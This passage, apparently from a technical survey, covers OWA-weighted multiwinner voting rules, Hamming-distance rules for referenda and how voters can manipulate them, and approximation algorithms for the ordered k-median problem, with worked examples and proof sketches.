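In *OWA-Based Extensions of the Chamberlin–Courant Rule*, Elkind and Ismaili (2015) count only each agent's utility for their favourite committee member, then apply weights to these utilities across agents. In their example, a conference can order six kinds of snack from a menu of more than 30. If a few participants are very picky, the organisers may prefer to feed them separately, so the rule gives the d lowest utilities no weight. With other weights, the rule counts only the d least happy participants, or maximises the lowest utility and breaks ties by the sum of utilities.

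Suppose three voters rank six candidates a, c, e, b, d, f; two rank them b, d, f, a, c, e; and one ranks them e, f, d, b, c, a. With two seats, maximizing the sum elects {a, b} with 27 Borda points, but the last voter gets only 2. Several committees give every voter at least 3, and of these, {a, d} has the highest sum, 26.

Breaking ties by the sum makes the problem no harder than the ordinary Chamberlin–Courant rule. For each possible minimum z, the algorithm sets every utility below z to 0 and adds a large bonus to the others. The best committee under the ordinary rule then receives n bonuses exactly when some committee gives all n agents at least z. Elkind and Ismaili mistakenly compare the score with K bonuses, a test that K satisfied agents would be enough to pass.

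If voters are single-peaked, the left-to-right algorithm for the ordinary Chamberlin–Courant rule can also find a winning committee under the rule that ignores the d least happy voters. It only needs to keep track of how many voters it has counted, and it works for any utilities. Elkind and Ismaili extend the method to all weight vectors with a fixed number of different weights, if the utilities are not too large. They also extend it to single-crossing voters.

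They left open the leximin rule, which maximises the lowest utility, then the second lowest, and so on, and therefore needs a different weight for every agent. This case reduces to the ordinary rule. With Borda utilities, each agent with utility u gets a penalty of (n + 1)^(m − 1 − u). The penalty of one agent at any utility level is then larger than the combined penalties of n agents at higher levels, so the committee with the smallest total penalty is the leximin winner. In the example above, the penalties are powers of 7 and add up to 66 for {a, d}, 108 for {a, f} and 348 for {a, b}. Because the penalty falls as utility rises, each agent's favourite member stays the same, and the existing algorithms for single-peaked and single-crossing voters find the winner in polynomial time. For other utilities, the exponent can be the number of utility values in the election that are higher than u.

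The case of small groups with general weights remains difficult. The matching method for weights within agents involves guessing an order, and it works because a wrong guess never overstates a score. This condition fails when guessing the order of the agents, because a wrong guess moves the largest weight away from the worst-off agent and so overstates the score.

### Distances between ballots and decisions

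Amanatidis, Barrot and colleagues (2015), in *Multiple Referenda and Multiwinner Elections Using Hamming Distances*, measure an agent's dissatisfaction by the Hamming distance, the number of candidates or proposals on which her approval ballot differs from the outcome. They sort the distances from largest to smallest and choose the outcome that minimises their weighted sum. Equal weights give the minisum rule. If the number of winners is not fixed, this rule accepts whatever a majority approves. The weights (1, 0, ..., 0) give the minimax rule, which minimises the largest distance.

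In one example, five coauthors vote on whether to use Dropbox, hold a meeting, do more work and allow acceptance as a short paper. The majority accepts the first two proposals and rejects the others, which is the opposite of what the fifth coauthor wants on every point. Minimax avoids this but leaves 11 of the 16 possible decisions tied with a largest distance of 3. The weights 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1 narrow the choice to two decisions: accepting only Dropbox, or accepting everything except more work.

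Distance is a questionable measure of dissatisfaction when ballots differ in length. In a committee of three, a voter who approves ten candidates and gets three of them is at distance 7, while a voter who approves one candidate and doesn't get that candidate is at distance 4. Under the rule, the first voter counts as worse off, although she approves every member of the committee.

With a fixed committee size, finding the best committee is NP-hard when the rule counts only the d largest distances, for every d from 1 to n − 1. Ignoring just the happiest voter is enough to make the problem hard, much as ignoring one item per agent was under (K−1)-best weights. Ignoring a fixed number of the unhappiest voters is easy, because an algorithm can try every group of voters to leave out, find the minisum committee for the rest, and keep the best result. With 100 voters and two to ignore, this takes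 4,950 minisum elections. The method works because leaving out the unhappiest voters gives the lowest possible total, so the algorithm can minimize over voters and committees together. Leaving out the happiest voters gives the highest total, so the algorithm would have to find the committee that minimizes this maximum.

The hard cases have good approximations. For the d largest distances, Amanatidis and colleagues use linear programming to find a committee whose score is at most twice the minimum. The minisum committee, which is much simpler to find, is within a factor of 3 for any weights that favour large distances. The proof needs only the triangle inequality:

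1. Let S be the minisum committee and O the best committee under the chosen weights. For every voter, the distance from S to O is at most the sum of her distances to both.
2. Averaging over the voters, the distance from S to O is at most twice their average distance to O, because S has the lowest average.
3. Each voter's distance to S therefore exceeds her distance to O by at most twice that average.
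4. Since the weights sum to 1 and favour large distances, the average is at most O's score, so S scores at most three times as much as O.

Giving more weight to larger distances, to protect unhappy voters, also rewards exaggeration. Suppose one voter wants to reject two proposals and another wants to accept only the second. Rejecting both then ties with accepting only the second. If the tie-break favours accepting the second, the first voter can gain by pretending to want only the first proposal. Accepting only the second is now at distance 2 from her ballot, while rejecting both is at distance 1 from each ballot. Accepting both is also at distance 1 from each, so the group rejects both if the tie-break prefers that outcome.

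Barrot, Lang and Yokoo (2017), in *Manipulation of Hamming-based Approval Voting for Multiple Referenda and Committee Elections*, prove that when the number of winners is not fixed, minisum is the only rule with nonincreasing weights that a voter cannot manipulate. With an odd number of voters, some slightly unequal weights are also immune, but only because they always give the same result as minisum. In simulations, the share of elections that a voter could manipulate rose almost linearly with the orness of the weights, from minisum to minimax.

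### The ordered k-median problem

In the ordered k-median problem, a planner opens k facilities, and each client's cost is the distance to the nearest one. The planner sorts the costs from largest to smallest, applies nonincreasing weights, and minimises the weighted sum. Equal weights give the k-median problem, counting only the largest cost gives k-center, and counting the d largest gives the d-centrum problem. If clients are voters and facilities are committee members, this is a Chamberlin–Courant rule with distances in place of utilities.

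The sum of the d largest costs is awkward to work with because the location of the facilities determines which clients count. Chakrabarty and Swamy replace it with a sum over all clients. For any threshold ρ, the d largest costs add up to at most dρ plus the total amount by which individual costs exceed ρ, and the two are equal if ρ is the d-th largest cost. With costs 9, 7, 4 and 2, d = 2 and ρ = 7, this gives 14 + 2 = 16, which equals 9 + 7. An algorithm can try different thresholds, and for each one, every client adds a term that depends only on that client's own cost. These reduced costs no longer satisfy the triangle inequality, which complicates the analysis.

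The guarantees for general weights have improved in several steps:

- Aouad and Segev, in *The ordered k-median problem*, came within a factor proportional to log n of the lowest cost, and within 2 + ε on tree networks, for any ε > 0.
- Byrka, Sornat and Spoerhase (2017), in *Constant-Factor Approximation for Ordered k-Median*, gave a constant factor, 38.
- Chakrabarty and Swamy lowered this to 18 + ε and then, in 2018, to 5 + ε.

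Pulyassary and Swamy (2026) mention no better factor in the literature review of *Adaptive Sampling for Minimum-Norm k-Clustering*. The factor can be smaller when the weights are equal. *A Better-than-2 Approximation for k-Median Part I* (2026) and *A Better-than-2 Approximation for k-Median Part II* (2026) achieve a factor below 2, improving on the previous record, which *Part II* gives as 2 + ε. If the running time may grow steeply with k, *On Tight FPT Time Approximation Algorithms for k-Clustering Problems* (2025) reaches a factor of 1 + 4/e + ε, or about 2.47, for the worst-served half of the clients, while exceeding a prescribed limit on the largest distance by at most a factor of 3.

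These algorithms need to know the distances, which voters' rankings don't reveal. Suppose four voters, who are also the candidates, form two pairs far apart, and three of them will get seats. The rankings show who is paired with whom, but not which pair is closer together. If one pair shares a location and the other doesn't, every voter is at distance zero from a winner only if the candidate left out is from the first pair. A rule that uses only rankings may leave out a member of the second pair instead, so its distortion is unbounded.

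Pulyassary and Swamy (2025), in *Constant-Factor Distortion Mechanisms for k-Committee Election*, show that a few questions about actual distances are enough to avoid this. When the voters are also the candidates, asking each voter a number of questions proportional to log K times log n gives constant distortion with constant probability, whether the rule counts only the worst-off voter, all voters, or any number in between.
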